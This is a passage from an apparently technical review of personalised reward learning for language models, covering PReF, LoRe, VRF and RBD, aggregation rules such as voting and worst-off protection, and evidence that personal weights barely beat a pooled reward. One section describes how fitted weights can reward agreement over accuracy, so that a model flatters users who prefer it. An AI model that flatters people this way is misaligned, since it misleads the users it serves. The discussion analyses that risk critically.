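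Participants also rated predictions for pairs of options on which the corrected and uncorrected models tended to disagree. They rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate in all four conditions, including the one where its measured accuracy had not improved. People's approval of a profile they have just edited is therefore poor evidence that it predicts their choices.

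## How are the weights used to choose responses for one person or for many?

A person's weights combine the K scores of each response into one reward, which can be used to rank responses for that person. A system can use the weights to change what the person reads by ranking finished responses, making the language model more likely to write high-reward ones, or combining several language models that each favour one direction.

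### Picking the best of N

For one person, best-of-N sampling ranks the N responses by the personal reward, $w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$. In the flight example, responses A, B and C score (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2) for brevity and warmth. A person with weights (1, 0) gets A, and people with weights (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) get C. The brevity and warmth scores are the same for everyone, so when the weights change, the system only has to rerank the same candidates.

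Best-of-N can only return a response the language model has generated. If 5% of the model's responses are the kind a person wants, eight samples have a 34% chance of including at least one, and 45 samples have a 90% chance. People with unusual tastes therefore need more samples than people whose tastes match what the model usually generates.

### Tilting the language model

The second route changes how likely the language model is to write each response. With the personal reward, and with the strength $\eta$ of the earlier formula written as $1/\beta$, the new distribution is

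$$\pi_u(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_u(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_u(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z_u(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_0$, a measure of how far it departs from the original model. Suppose $\pi_0$ is equally likely to write A, B or C. For the person with weights (1, 0), the tilted model writes A 67% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$.

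Doubling a person's weights has the same effect on tilting as halving $\beta$. Since larger weights mean more consistent choices in the Bradley–Terry model, tilting shifts the model's responses more for people who choose more consistently. The size of the weights doesn't affect best-of-N, because doubling them leaves the ranking unchanged.

Nobody can compute $Z_u(x)$ directly, because it is a sum over all possible responses. Reinforcement learning can approximate the tilted model, but every change in the weights requires another training run. For their simulated PRISM users, Shenfeld and colleagues instead used value augmented sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts each next token's probability according to its expected reward. The expected reward of an unfinished response is the sum of its K expected scores, weighted by $w_u$, so the same K estimates work for every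 user. The method is approximate because exact tilting requires the expectation of $\exp(r_u/\beta)$, which is not a weighted sum of K shared numbers.

### Combining K models

A developer can also train one language model per direction and mix them for each person. Rewarded soups, a method by Ramé and colleagues (2023), averages the models' parameters:

$$\theta_u = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\theta_k$$

Personalized Soups, by Jang and colleagues (2023), applies the same idea to preferences about style and content. A network made by averaging the parameters of several networks may not behave like an average of those networks. Averaging tends to work when all K models started from the same model and their parameters have stayed close to it. Negative weights are riskier because they take the parameters outside the region between the trained models.

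Multi-objective decoding keeps the models separate and combines their output probabilities. If model $k$ is the original model tilted by $\phi_k$ alone, then

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_{u,k}} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\sum_k w_{u,k}}\,\exp\!\big(w_u\cdot\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Under the simplex constraint the weights sum to one, so the right-hand side is exactly the person's tilted model. If the weights don't sum to one, the right-hand side needs a further factor of $\pi_0$ to equal that model. In practice the system combines probabilities one token at a time and rescales them at each step, so the result is again approximate.

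| Route | Needed in advance | Work for each response | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Basis rewards | Write and score N responses | Rank the same candidates again |
| Retraining | Basis rewards | Write one response | Train again |
| Value augmented sampling | K value estimates | Write one response, scoring possible next tokens | No extra work |
| Averaged parameters | K language models | Write one response | Average again and load the new model |
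| Combined probabilities | K language models | Run K models for every token | No extra work |

The last two routes also make it expensive to refit the basis, because the developer would have to train all K models again.

### Do people prefer the personalised text?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, though their chart of individual results shows 25. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, with a focus on science and engineering. PReF learned its basis from the simulated users with two strong tastes each. Each volunteer saw two responses to each of 30 prompts and could choose either or neither. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons and used them to fit the volunteer's weights. The other 15 comparisons, on random prompts, were between a default GPT-4o response and a personalised one. The volunteers did not know about the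 switch.

The researchers could not retrain GPT-4o, so they used a form of best-of-N. They had GPT-4o revise its default response to fit various random pairs of traits, and chose the revision with the highest reward under the volunteer's weights. The personalised response won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if every comparison were independent, which fits the large differences between volunteers. Some preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent.

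These volunteers liked the selected revisions better than the default, but the study does not show that their personal weights were the reason. Revising a response, or picking the best of a large pool by any sensible reward, may improve it for everyone. The study had no control condition in which volunteers saw the revision that a pooled reward model ranked highest. The simulations did include a pooled reward, and PReF's win rate was around 10% higher than the pooled reward's on PRISM and more than 25% higher on the users with two strong tastes. PReF won about 77% to 80% of comparisons on PRISM, so if the 10% means percentage points, the pooled reward won close to 70% without personalisation.

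Lee and colleagues included this control in their test of VRF, but no people took part. For each query from an unseen PRISM user, GPT-5 mini wrote eight responses, each in a style described by the label of one preference direction. Each method picked one response, and GPT-5.1 compared it with the pooled model's pick. VRF did best in every group of users, including users with only three to five reference comparisons. But the researchers report win rates relative to the lowest one in the experiment, so the results rank the methods but don't show whether any beat the pooled model more than half the time. The responses also varied along VRF's own directions, which may have favoured VRF.

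### Why a language model is a poor stand-in for the person

The judge in the VRF test read a profile of the user's demographics, preferences and values, then judged which response suited that user better. Two people with the same profile get the same verdict even if they prefer different responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models told to adopt a viewpoint are often inconsistent or stereotyped, and miss finer differences between groups.

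Random mistakes by a judge make personalisation look weaker than it is. If a judge agrees with the user 65% of the time, regardless of which response is personalised, a true win rate of 80% is measured as 59%. Stereotyping can make personalisation look stronger than it is. If both the reward model and the judge associate older users with formal prose, the formal response wins even when a particular older user dislikes it.

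This problem is worse when a language model also supplies the training choices. On PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted the weights to choices that GPT-4o made on the participants' behalf, and a language model then judged the results. Responses that followed the participants' own written instructions for a chatbot beat unpersonalised ones in 61.9% of comparisons, while PReF's responses did so in 76.7% after five simulated answers. PReF may have scored higher because it had learned how GPT-4o simulates the participants, information that the written instructions did not contain.

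A useful check would be to give the judge somebody else's profile. A judge can agree with people often just by picking the better response, so only the additional agreement from using the correct profile shows that its choices reflect that person's preferences.

### Averaging can return at the last step

Sometimes one response has to serve many people, for example in a group chat or on a public information page. A developer who has learned everyone's weights might then simply average them. Suppose a single direction divides the population, with a weight of +1 for 60% of people and −1 for the other 40%. The mean weight is

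$$0.6\times 1 + 0.4\times(-1) = 0.2$$

If two responses differ by $d$ on this direction, their mean rewards differ by $0.2d$, which has the same sign as the difference in the majority's rewards. The majority's preferred response therefore wins for every prompt. Best-of-N makes the same choice with a weight of 0.2 as with a weight of 1, so the minority has no effect on the result. The system models people separately during reward learning but averages their rewards when it chooses a response.

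If the minority's weight were −2, the mean weight would be −0.2, and the minority's preference would decide every choice. A minority can therefore outweigh a majority just by choosing more consistently.

Other rules make different guarantees. Suppose responses A, M and B score +2, 0 and −2 on the divisive direction.

| Rule | Response | Average reward for the 60% | Average reward for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
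| Average the weights | A | 2 | −2 |
| Maximise the worst-off group's reward | M | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | A | 2 | −2 |
| Sample in proportion to the groups | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Use each person's own weights | A for the majority, B for the minority | 2 | 2 |

Only the last rule satisfies everybody, but it requires separate responses.

### Protecting the worst-off group

With a fixed set of responses, the rule that Chakraborty and colleagues use guarantees that no other choice would give the worst-off group more. The rule ignores group size, so a group of 1% can determine the result as easily as a group of 40%.

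The guarantee also requires comparing rewards between groups, which preference comparisons do not allow. Adding 2 to every score in the example changes no choice probability, but A, M and B would then score 4, 2 and 0. The minority's rewards would be −4, −2 and 0, the majority's would be 4, 2 and 0, and the rule would choose B instead of M. A designer needs a common zero point, such as the average reward each group gets from the original language model, and has to justify that choice on grounds other than the data.

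### Voting with fitted models

Voting avoids comparing rewards between people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury of fitted personal reward models. The language model writes a varied set of candidates, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Multiplying someone's weights by a positive number doesn't change their ranking, so people whose consistent choices produce larger weights get no extra influence. But rankings also don't record how strongly people prefer a response, so a slight preference held by 60% of jurors defeats a strong opposing preference held by 40%.

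Freedman mainly aims to keep a system up to date as values change. The basis stays fixed, and a small group of new participants periodically answers some of the original questions. The models fitted to their answers are then added to the jury.

The demonstration uses simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Freedman chose their typical weights by hand on six moral dimensions, including care, equality, authority and purity. Reward models fitted to their simulated choices ordered between 86% and 91% of response pairs the same way as the true rewards. Juries of 30 then voted on ten responses to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four rules:

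- Plurality picks the response with the most first places.
- Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places and transfers its votes.
- Borda count rewards a high average position.
- Copeland's method picks the response that beats the most others in majority contests.

When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed in seven of nine cases. With equal numbers from each century, they agreed in only one of three. In the other two, gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff picked the sixteenth-century jury's favourite, while Borda and Copeland picked the twentieth-century jury's. This is probably because the sixteenth-century jurors agreed closely with one another and so concentrated their first-place votes on one response. The winner also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, the response that won most often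 under instant runoff won in only 41% of 200 randomly drawn mixed juries.

Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because the near-identical responses that language models tend to write cannot change its outcome. But choosing a voting rule means deciding whose preferences count, and Freedman warns that a vote can make an unrepresentative jury seem democratically legitimate.

A theorem bounds how far the jury can lag behind the population. If values move by at most $\delta$ per period and the jury includes everyone recruited in the last $\omega$ periods, outdated jurors add at most

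$$\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

to the error. A longer window gives a larger jury but an older one. The theorem measures values only within the fixed basis, so it does not cover people who come to care about something that no direction scores. The fixed basis also weakens Freedman's suggestion that a diverse jury would be hard for a language model to exploit. All the jurors use the same K scores, so a response that exploits a flaw in one of them can win votes from everyone who gives that score a positive weight.

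### Respecting unanimity and majorities

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) starts from properties that a group ranking should have. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the group ranking places it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce it, the rule for combining people's preferences returns that ranking.

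A linear reward fitted to everyone's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model can violate both. In an example adapted from their proof, 60% of people have weights (1, 2) on brevity and warmth, 40% have (−1, 0), and three responses score (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). If everybody ranks all three, the best single set of weights is about (0.27, 0), because brevity alone is enough to match the overall win rates. We then add a near-copy of each response that is 0.01 less brief, and make the third copy 0.01 warmer as well. Both groups give the third copy 0.01 more reward than its original, but under the fitted weights it gets about 0.003 less.

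Averaging the personal weights avoids this error. The mean weights, (0.2, 1.2), favour the copy, because when everyone's reward is higher for one response, the mean reward is too. Averaging after fitting therefore guarantees Pareto optimality, but not majority consistency, as the example of the minority with a weight of −2 showed.

Ge and colleagues construct a rule that guarantees both. It gives each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority. Among the responses that some linear reward could rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, the rule puts the one with the highest score in first place. It fills the remaining places in the same way. The rule also ranks a response first whenever most people do, and the winner still wins if someone moves it up their ranking. The rule requires only the majority's preference between each pair of responses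 and a list of the unanimous preferences, both of which a designer could estimate from fitted personal models.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, on both synthetic and real data. Neither axiom protects a minority. In the 60–40 population, pairwise majority consistency requires ranking responses as the majority does on every prompt, which is also what averaging did.

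### Matching the share of people on each side

Halpern and colleagues replace the single group reward with a small set of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$, with shares $\alpha_j$ that sum to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses,

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,A) > r_j(x,B)\big] = \text{the share of people who prefer A}$$

In the 60–40 population, two opposed reward functions with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 achieve this. A single reward function assigns everyone the same preference, so its squared error is at least $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

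A small set of reward functions can approximate a population's preferences well. If a designer draws $k$ people at random and uses their reward functions, the expected squared error for a pair of responses is $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer response A. This is at most $1/(4k)$, or 0.01 with 25 people. The designer could make this draw using fitted personal weights. Halpern and colleagues' method doesn't need those weights, only the share of annotators who chose each response. It adds one reward model at a time, training each on the error left by the previous ones. On four datasets, two to four models usually had a lower calibration error than any single deterministic reward could achieve.

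That comparison counts only which response a reward ranks higher. A single Bradley–Terry model could also predict a 60% share, but it would lead to one language model for everybody, whereas the set leads to several. Those language models don't necessarily match real groups of people, since many different populations could produce the same anonymous votes.

A developer can use the set of language models to show people a range of answers, let each person pick a model, or sample a model at random according to the share of people who hold each view. Sampling guarantees that each view appears as often as people hold it, but a 40% minority then gets its preferred response only 40% of the time.

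Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove extreme reward functions, which disagree with the population several times more often than the best single reward function does. This could remove a reward function that represents a real minority. If 80% of people always disagree with the other 20%, the majority's reward function disagrees with a random person 20% of the time, and the minority's does so 80% of the time. A threshold of three times the minimum, or 60%, would remove the minority's reward function.

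### Should people get what they have chosen?

A system that can give different people different responses can avoid conflicts between their preferences by following each person's weights. The objections are that this encourages flattery, narrows people's views and creates a profile of them.

Preference comparisons record which response someone chose, which may not be the one that served them better. If some people tend to choose responses that agree with them, fitting can produce a direction that rewards agreement. A pooled reward can also encourage flattery, but with personal weights, the people who like flattery most would get the most of it. The human test of PReF could not have detected this because it measured immediate preference, and people may immediately prefer a flattering response.

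Because the reward is a weighted sum, a designer can remove one term without changing the others. Suppose someone has a weight of 1 on accuracy and 1.5 on agreement. A response that points out a flaw in their plan scores 2 on accuracy and −1 on agreement, for a reward of 0.5. A response that praises the plan scores 0 on accuracy and 1 on agreement, for a reward of 1.5, so it ranks higher. If the designer sets the agreement weight to zero, the rewards become 2 and 0, and the criticism ranks first. To do this, the designer has to find the agreement direction, which is difficult when the columns are unlabelled and can be rotated.

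Personal weights could narrow what people read, because someone whose weights favour one political outlook may keep getting responses from that side. They would then be choosing between similar responses, so their choices would give little evidence of whether their views had changed. Halpern and colleagues cite the risk of echo chambers and polarisation as a reason to use a few reward functions instead of one per person, and suggest neutral answers on highly contested issues. A single reward also narrows what people read, by giving everybody similar responses. Personal weights may reduce variety for each reader while increasing it across the population. A system could give each reader more variety by sometimes including responses that their weights rank low.

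Profiling is a concern because even a few weights can reveal a lot about a person. Weights on Freedman's moral dimensions, for instance, would be a rough guide to someone's politics. The linear model partly addresses this because a server can send N responses, each with its K scores, to the person's device, which stores the weights and makes the choice. The server never needs the weights, although it may infer something about them from how the conversation continues.

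Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, accept that personalised language models are likely to spread, and propose governing them through three tiers of restrictions and requirements. Governments and the organisations that deploy a model set the outer limits, and users adapt it within them. A best-of-N system can enforce such limits by discarding prohibited responses before applying anyone's weights. Tilting can make a prohibited response likely even if the original model rarely writes it. For example, a response with a probability of one in a million becomes about three times as likely as all the others together if its reward is $15\beta$ higher than theirs, because $e^{15}$ is about 3.3 million.

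## Do personal weights predict real people's choices better than one shared reward?

The best personal models clearly predict simulated users' held-out choices better than a pooled reward model does. For real people, the reported gains range from zero to ten percentage points, and the largest gain is disputed.

To show that personal weights help, researchers need a personal model that beats a pooled model fitted to the same comparisons. Beating an existing reward model isn't enough, because fitting almost any reward to the new data improves on it. Eldagla and colleagues, who developed RBD, found that a single shared direction fitted to PRISM predicted 63.3% of held-out choices in that dataset, compared with 59.0% for the original reward model. On Community Alignment, the same direction predicted only 59.8%, less than the original model's 63.6%, while a shared direction fitted to Community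 Alignment itself predicted 70.5%. A model can therefore learn a lot about one dataset's prompts, responses and participants without any record of who made which choice.

### Simulated users

In their PersonalLLM experiments, Bose and colleagues drew each simulated user's weights on the ten reward models from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its parameter α controls how evenly a user's weight is spread. With α = 0.001, nearly every user follows a single reward model. With α = 0.1, which they call "near uniform", a typical user still has most of their weight on about two of the ten. For each prompt, the simulated user compares their highest- and lowest-ranked responses out of eight and always chooses the higher-ranked one.

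Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, learned its basis from 1,000 users with 45 comparisons each, then estimated weights for 1,000 new users from nine comparisons each. In the most diverse population, it correctly predicted 93.8% of held-out choices, compared with 86.4% for the pooled model, which uses one shared reward. The gap was smaller in the least diverse population (96.0% versus 93.2%), as one would expect if LoRe's advantage came from differences between users.

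The simulation suits the model in almost every respect. The rewards have rank ten at most, the true weights satisfy LoRe's simplex constraint, and the users never choose carelessly. New users come from the same distribution as the users whose choices were used to learn the basis. The experimenters built a shared basis into the simulation, so LoRe's success shows that it can recover such a basis from a few dozen comparisons per person when one exists, but not that real people have one.

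Even recovery depends on the implementation. When Lee and colleagues ran LoRe on the most diverse population, it did slightly worse than their pooled model. Lee and colleagues retrained a small 0.6-billion-parameter language model, whereas Bose and colleagues fitted linear directions to frozen embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

### Two sets of results for the same method

The same two groups also tested LoRe on real people. The table gives accuracy averaged over seen and unseen users.

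| Dataset | Pooled, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Pooled, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 86.4% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse | 93.2% | 96.0% | 94.7% | 92.6% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | 60.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 63.7% | 66.5% | 60.9% | 61.7% |
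| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% |

Reddit TL;DR is the only dataset on which both groups found LoRe ahead of the pooled model. In both cases its lead roughly halved when each seen user supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100. If the lead came from personal differences, more data should have increased it or left it about the same, because extra comparisons make a personal model less noisy but can't make a pooled model represent disagreement. The narrowing suggests that part of LoRe's lead came from learning shared tastes better from little data. However, each experiment had only 20 seen and 20 unseen workers, so a few unusual people could have affected the pattern. VRF reached 62.9% in the larger setting, two points above the pooled model.

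The two groups disagree about whether LoRe beats the pooled model on PRISM. For unseen users, Bose and colleagues report 71.0% for LoRe and 61.0% for the pooled model, while Lee and colleagues report 59.7% for LoRe and 60.2% for the pooled model. In Lee and colleagues' results, their own VRF did better than both, at 61.6% for unseen users and 61.8% overall.

A ten-point gain is larger than it sounds. A choice depends on the person's reward difference plus some noise. If both are roughly normal, and ρ is the correlation between this sum and the reward difference that a model predicts, then

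$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

and $\rho^2$ is the share of the variation behind people's choices that the model explains. An accuracy of 61% corresponds to 11%, and an accuracy of 71% to 38%. LoRe's personal weights would therefore have more than tripled the explained variation for unseen users, although Bose and colleagues had an average of only 3.9 comparisons from each of them to fit the weights. Lee and colleagues had 9.6 from each, so if people differed that much, their personal models should have found it more easily. VRF's overall lead on PRISM raises the explained variation only from about 10% to 13%.

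It isn't clear that personal weights produced even this gain. VRF also differs from the pooled model in its loss function and penalties. When Lee and colleagues gave VRF the ordinary logistic loss, which the pooled model uses, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, almost two points below the pooled model. They also searched a grid of 240 settings for VRF, but tuned each of the other methods by that method's original protocol. A cleaner test would keep VRF as it is but infer each person's weights from somebody else's comparisons. If accuracy stayed at 61.8%, the gain would not come from fitting the weights to the person.

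### The disputed preprocessing

Eldagla and colleagues suggest that LoRe's high accuracy on PRISM comes from a formatting flaw in its released code, which put brackets and quotation marks around rejected responses only. With this flaw, LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 98%. Accuracy fell to about 59%, the same as the original reward model's, after Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way and discarded 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected response.

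Eldagla and colleagues tie the flaw to PRISM, for which they had to recompute all the embeddings. They don't report it for PersonalLLM or Reddit TL;DR. They also write that private correspondence with the LoRe team "indicates that those numbers [the published accuracies] were affected" by the flaw. Outsiders can't check this correspondence, so the claim rests on their account.

The 98% is not a published result. In their April 2025 paper, Bose and colleagues report 71.0% on PRISM. The flaw in the released code doesn't explain the 71.0%, because it would have raised LoRe's accuracy much further. It would also have helped the pooled model just as much, since a single linear reward can detect brackets too, but that model reached only 62.5%. Perhaps an earlier version of the code had a milder form of the flaw, or the flaw affected only some of the comparisons.

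Eldagla and colleagues found a second mistake in the released code. The code loaded a column from an internal layer, which has no particular connection to reward, instead of the original reward model's last layer. This probably didn't affect the published baseline on PRISM. Bose and colleagues report 58.0% for the original reward model, close to the 59.0% that Eldagla and colleagues measured with the correct layer.

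The 71.0% is weak evidence for personal weights, whatever its exact cause. Two other groups have run LoRe on PRISM, and neither found that it beat a shared reward.

### Switching the personal terms off

Most comparisons between a personal and a pooled model change several things at once. RBD avoids this because researchers can set every personal deviation to zero after fitting and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

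Eldagla and colleagues ran this test on 200 English-language users of Community Alignment, each with at least 50 comparisons and typically about 225. They used frozen embeddings from the same family of reward models that LoRe used. They held out a fifth of the conversation turns for validation and another fifth for testing, and fitted five values of K from five random starts each. The original reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. RBD's accuracy was 3.0 percentage points higher, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across fits.

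All of RBD's gain comes from the shared direction. Eldagla and colleagues estimate that the personal terms contribute −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. The ± figure is the spread across values of K and random starts. All the fits used the same 200 people, so the spread doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling those people rather than others.

RBD's heavy penalty on deviations could have produced this result by forcing everybody's weights to be nearly equal. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tried nine penalty strengths, from 0 to 16. Even with no penalty, the personal terms contributed −0.0012 ± 0.0024. This mostly rules out the penalty as the explanation, but not completely, because training stopped when the validation objective levelled off, and early stopping also keeps deviations small. The personal terms also didn't help the 141 people with at least 200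 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

Another test replaced each person's fitted direction with a randomly chosen user's. If the directions captured individual tastes, this swap should make predictions of the person's choices worse. It made almost no difference on either PRISM or Community Alignment.

The results were no better for new users. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the basis and the shared weights to 140 people, froze both, and learned only a deviation for each of the other 60. The table shows averages over three random starts.

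| Comparisons from the new person | Shared direction only | With a personal deviation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

With five or ten comparisons, the deviation mostly fits noise. With 25 or 50, it does less harm but still doesn't improve predictions. The original reward model predicted 63.8% of these 60 people's choices, and the shared direction did 2.9 points better. This gain is almost the same as for the people whose data helped fit the direction, so the improvement carries over to new people.

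### Could RBD have found personal differences?

A method that can't detect personal differences would also give these results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on data where they knew the differences existed. For 60 simulated personas, the original reward model predicted 48.0% of choices and a single shared direction predicted 52.2%, both close to chance. A direction fitted to each persona predicted 91.1%. A persona's own direction predicted its choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another persona's direction did, on average over four random starts.

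This is an easy test because the personas were designed to have opposed tastes. Each persona also had about 240 comparisons, chose without noise, and never had to decide between responses it liked almost equally.

The second control used real PRISM embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues took the embedding difference between each chosen and rejected response and replaced its component along one direction with a fixed amount, positive for one group of people and negative for the other. This gave the two groups exactly opposite tastes. Each person had only 15 comparisons.

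With no added signal, RBD's accuracy was 54%, and personal directions were 54% accurate, compared with 57% for a single shared direction. When the added signal was half the length of a typical embedding difference, RBD's accuracy rose to 83% and that of personal directions to 88%, while the shared direction stayed at 57%. The results were nearly the same whether the added signal's direction was random or represented confidence or fluency.

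So fifteen comparisons are enough to detect a strong opposition between two groups, but the added signal was extremely strong. If an embedding difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction would be about 1/64 of its length. The weakest signal tested was half the length, or 32 times as large. Real embeddings vary more along some directions, so the ratio would be lower for those. The only other signal tested was eight times as strong as the weakest. Including weaker signals would make the control much more informative by showing at what point RBD stops finding them.

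### Other comparisons with a shared reward

Rezk and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion to Eldagla and colleagues. According to Kang, Rezk's team found that models without personalisation often do as well as or better than personalised ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting responses. Kang's summary gives no effect sizes.

Results are more mixed on a newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It uses one question from each of 2,830 users, with a rubric listing what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote one response that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. A reward model is correct if it scores the first response higher.

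| Reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO, which learns from a few examples per group | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe, which writes a description of the user | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, with no user information | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
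| Gemini 3 Flash, with no user information | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

Ma and colleagues trained the first five models themselves, all from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. GPO and VPL beat the pooled model by six to ten points in two domains and did slightly worse in the third. Yet Gemini 3 Flash did better than all of them without any information about the user, and Skywork's general reward model did better in all but one comparison.

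A judge with no user information can do well because the two responses also differ in general quality. Human raters gave the responses that followed the user's rubric an average of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others 4.3 to 4.6. A general reward model can use this gap of around half a point to tell the responses apart, although Ma and colleagues call the two sets similar in general quality. They acknowledge that users' rubrics partly overlap with what most people want.

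The benchmark provides little evidence about shared preference bases. PAL, the only method in the table that represents people as mixtures of shared prototypes, performed at chance. But PAL learns a person's position from several of their choices, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt it to data with one question per person. They didn't test LoRe or PReF. More importantly, nobody in this benchmark chose between the two responses. It measures whether a reward model can identify the response that follows a person's stated wishes, and people don't always choose that response.

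### Why the personal terms may not have helped

Too little data per person is the most obvious explanation, and it is more convincing for PRISM than for Community Alignment. By the rule of thumb from an earlier section, one more personal direction improves predictions only if it accounts for a squared reward difference of more than about $4/n$, where $n$ is the person's number of comparisons. With 15 comparisons, as on PRISM, the threshold is 0.27. A typical Community Alignment user had about 135 comparisons for training, which lowers it to 0.03. A shared reward with 63% accuracy, as on PRISM, has a mean squared difference of a little under 0.6, and one with 67% accuracy, as on Community Alignment, has about 1. A personal direction would therefore need about half the shared reward's mean squared difference to be worth estimating on PRISM, but only about 3% of it on Community Alignment.

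Two other results count against this explanation. People with more than 250 comparisons showed no gain. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on five Reddit TL;DR workers with more than 5,000 training comparisons each, the best personal model beat the best competing method by only 1.4 points.

Noise in people's choices makes each comparison less informative. If a random 30% of someone's choices are reversed, each choice carries only $(1-2\times0.3)^2 = 16\%$ as much information about their tastes, so a system needs about six times as many choices. Noise affects a shared reward less, because it averages out over the whole population, while personal weights depend on one person's choices. Kang cites evidence that annotators often disagree about responses of similar quality, but disagreement between people could reflect either noise or taste. Neither of Eldagla and colleagues' controls tests the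 effect of noise, because both used simulated preferences without random errors. Reversing some of the personas' choices and refitting would show how much noise RBD can tolerate. Researchers could then estimate the noise in real choices by asking people the same question twice.

The frozen embeddings may also lack the information that distinguishes one person's preferences from another's. They come from a reward model trained to predict which response people in general prefer, and nothing in that training encouraged the model to preserve qualities on which opposing tastes cancel out. The controls can't rule this out either, because their embeddings contained the relevant information by construction. The PRISM signal was added directly to the embeddings, and the personas' tastes were defined as directions within them.

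Lee and colleagues' results are more relevant here because they retrained the language model along with the basis, and their gain on PRISM was still under two points. Larger language models barely helped. With a form of retraining that used less compute, VRF's accuracy was 60.9% with 0.6 billion parameters and 61.6% with 8 billion. These results make it unlikely that large personal differences on PRISM were missed only because the embeddings were frozen. Nobody has reported the same test on Community Alignment, which has more data per person.

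A person's preferences may also conflict from one task or mood to another, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*. For example, someone who is usually cautious may take a risk after a particular event. A model with fixed weights can wrongly represent such a person as indifferent, because their opposite preferences cancel out.

Wang and colleagues trained language models on pairs of opposing preferences, such as seeking and avoiding risk, and found that one model could follow either when told which. That doesn't show how often real people switch between such preferences. Eldagla and colleagues held out individual turns, so a person's training data could include other turns from the same conversation, which gave conversation-specific tastes some chance to appear. But RBD gave each person one set of weights for all their conversations. A direct test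 would fit separate weights for each topic and check whether they predict a person's later choices on the same topic.

Candidate responses that are too similar could also hide disagreement, especially on PRISM, where nobody designed the responses to express different values. Lee and colleagues may have made this worse by keeping only the highest- and lowest-scored responses from each interaction, because the response one person scores lowest is often one that almost everyone would reject. Community Alignment is a much better test because its responses were deliberately varied, but RBD's personal terms didn't help there either. Still, responses can express different values without differing in the qualities that divide these particular users.

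The remaining possibility is that people's stable disagreements are small compared with what they agree on. That would explain why the shared direction works equally well for strangers, why a person's own direction predicts no better than somebody else's, and why more comparisons don't help. On Community Alignment, the shared reward explains about 26% of the variation behind people's choices, and even a gain of 0.3 percentage points from personal weights would add less than one percentage point to that share. Of the six explanations, this one fits the Community Alignment results most simply. But the evidence covers only 200 English-speaking users, one family of frozen embeddings and one set of weights per person. People may disagree consistently about things that such a model cannot represent.
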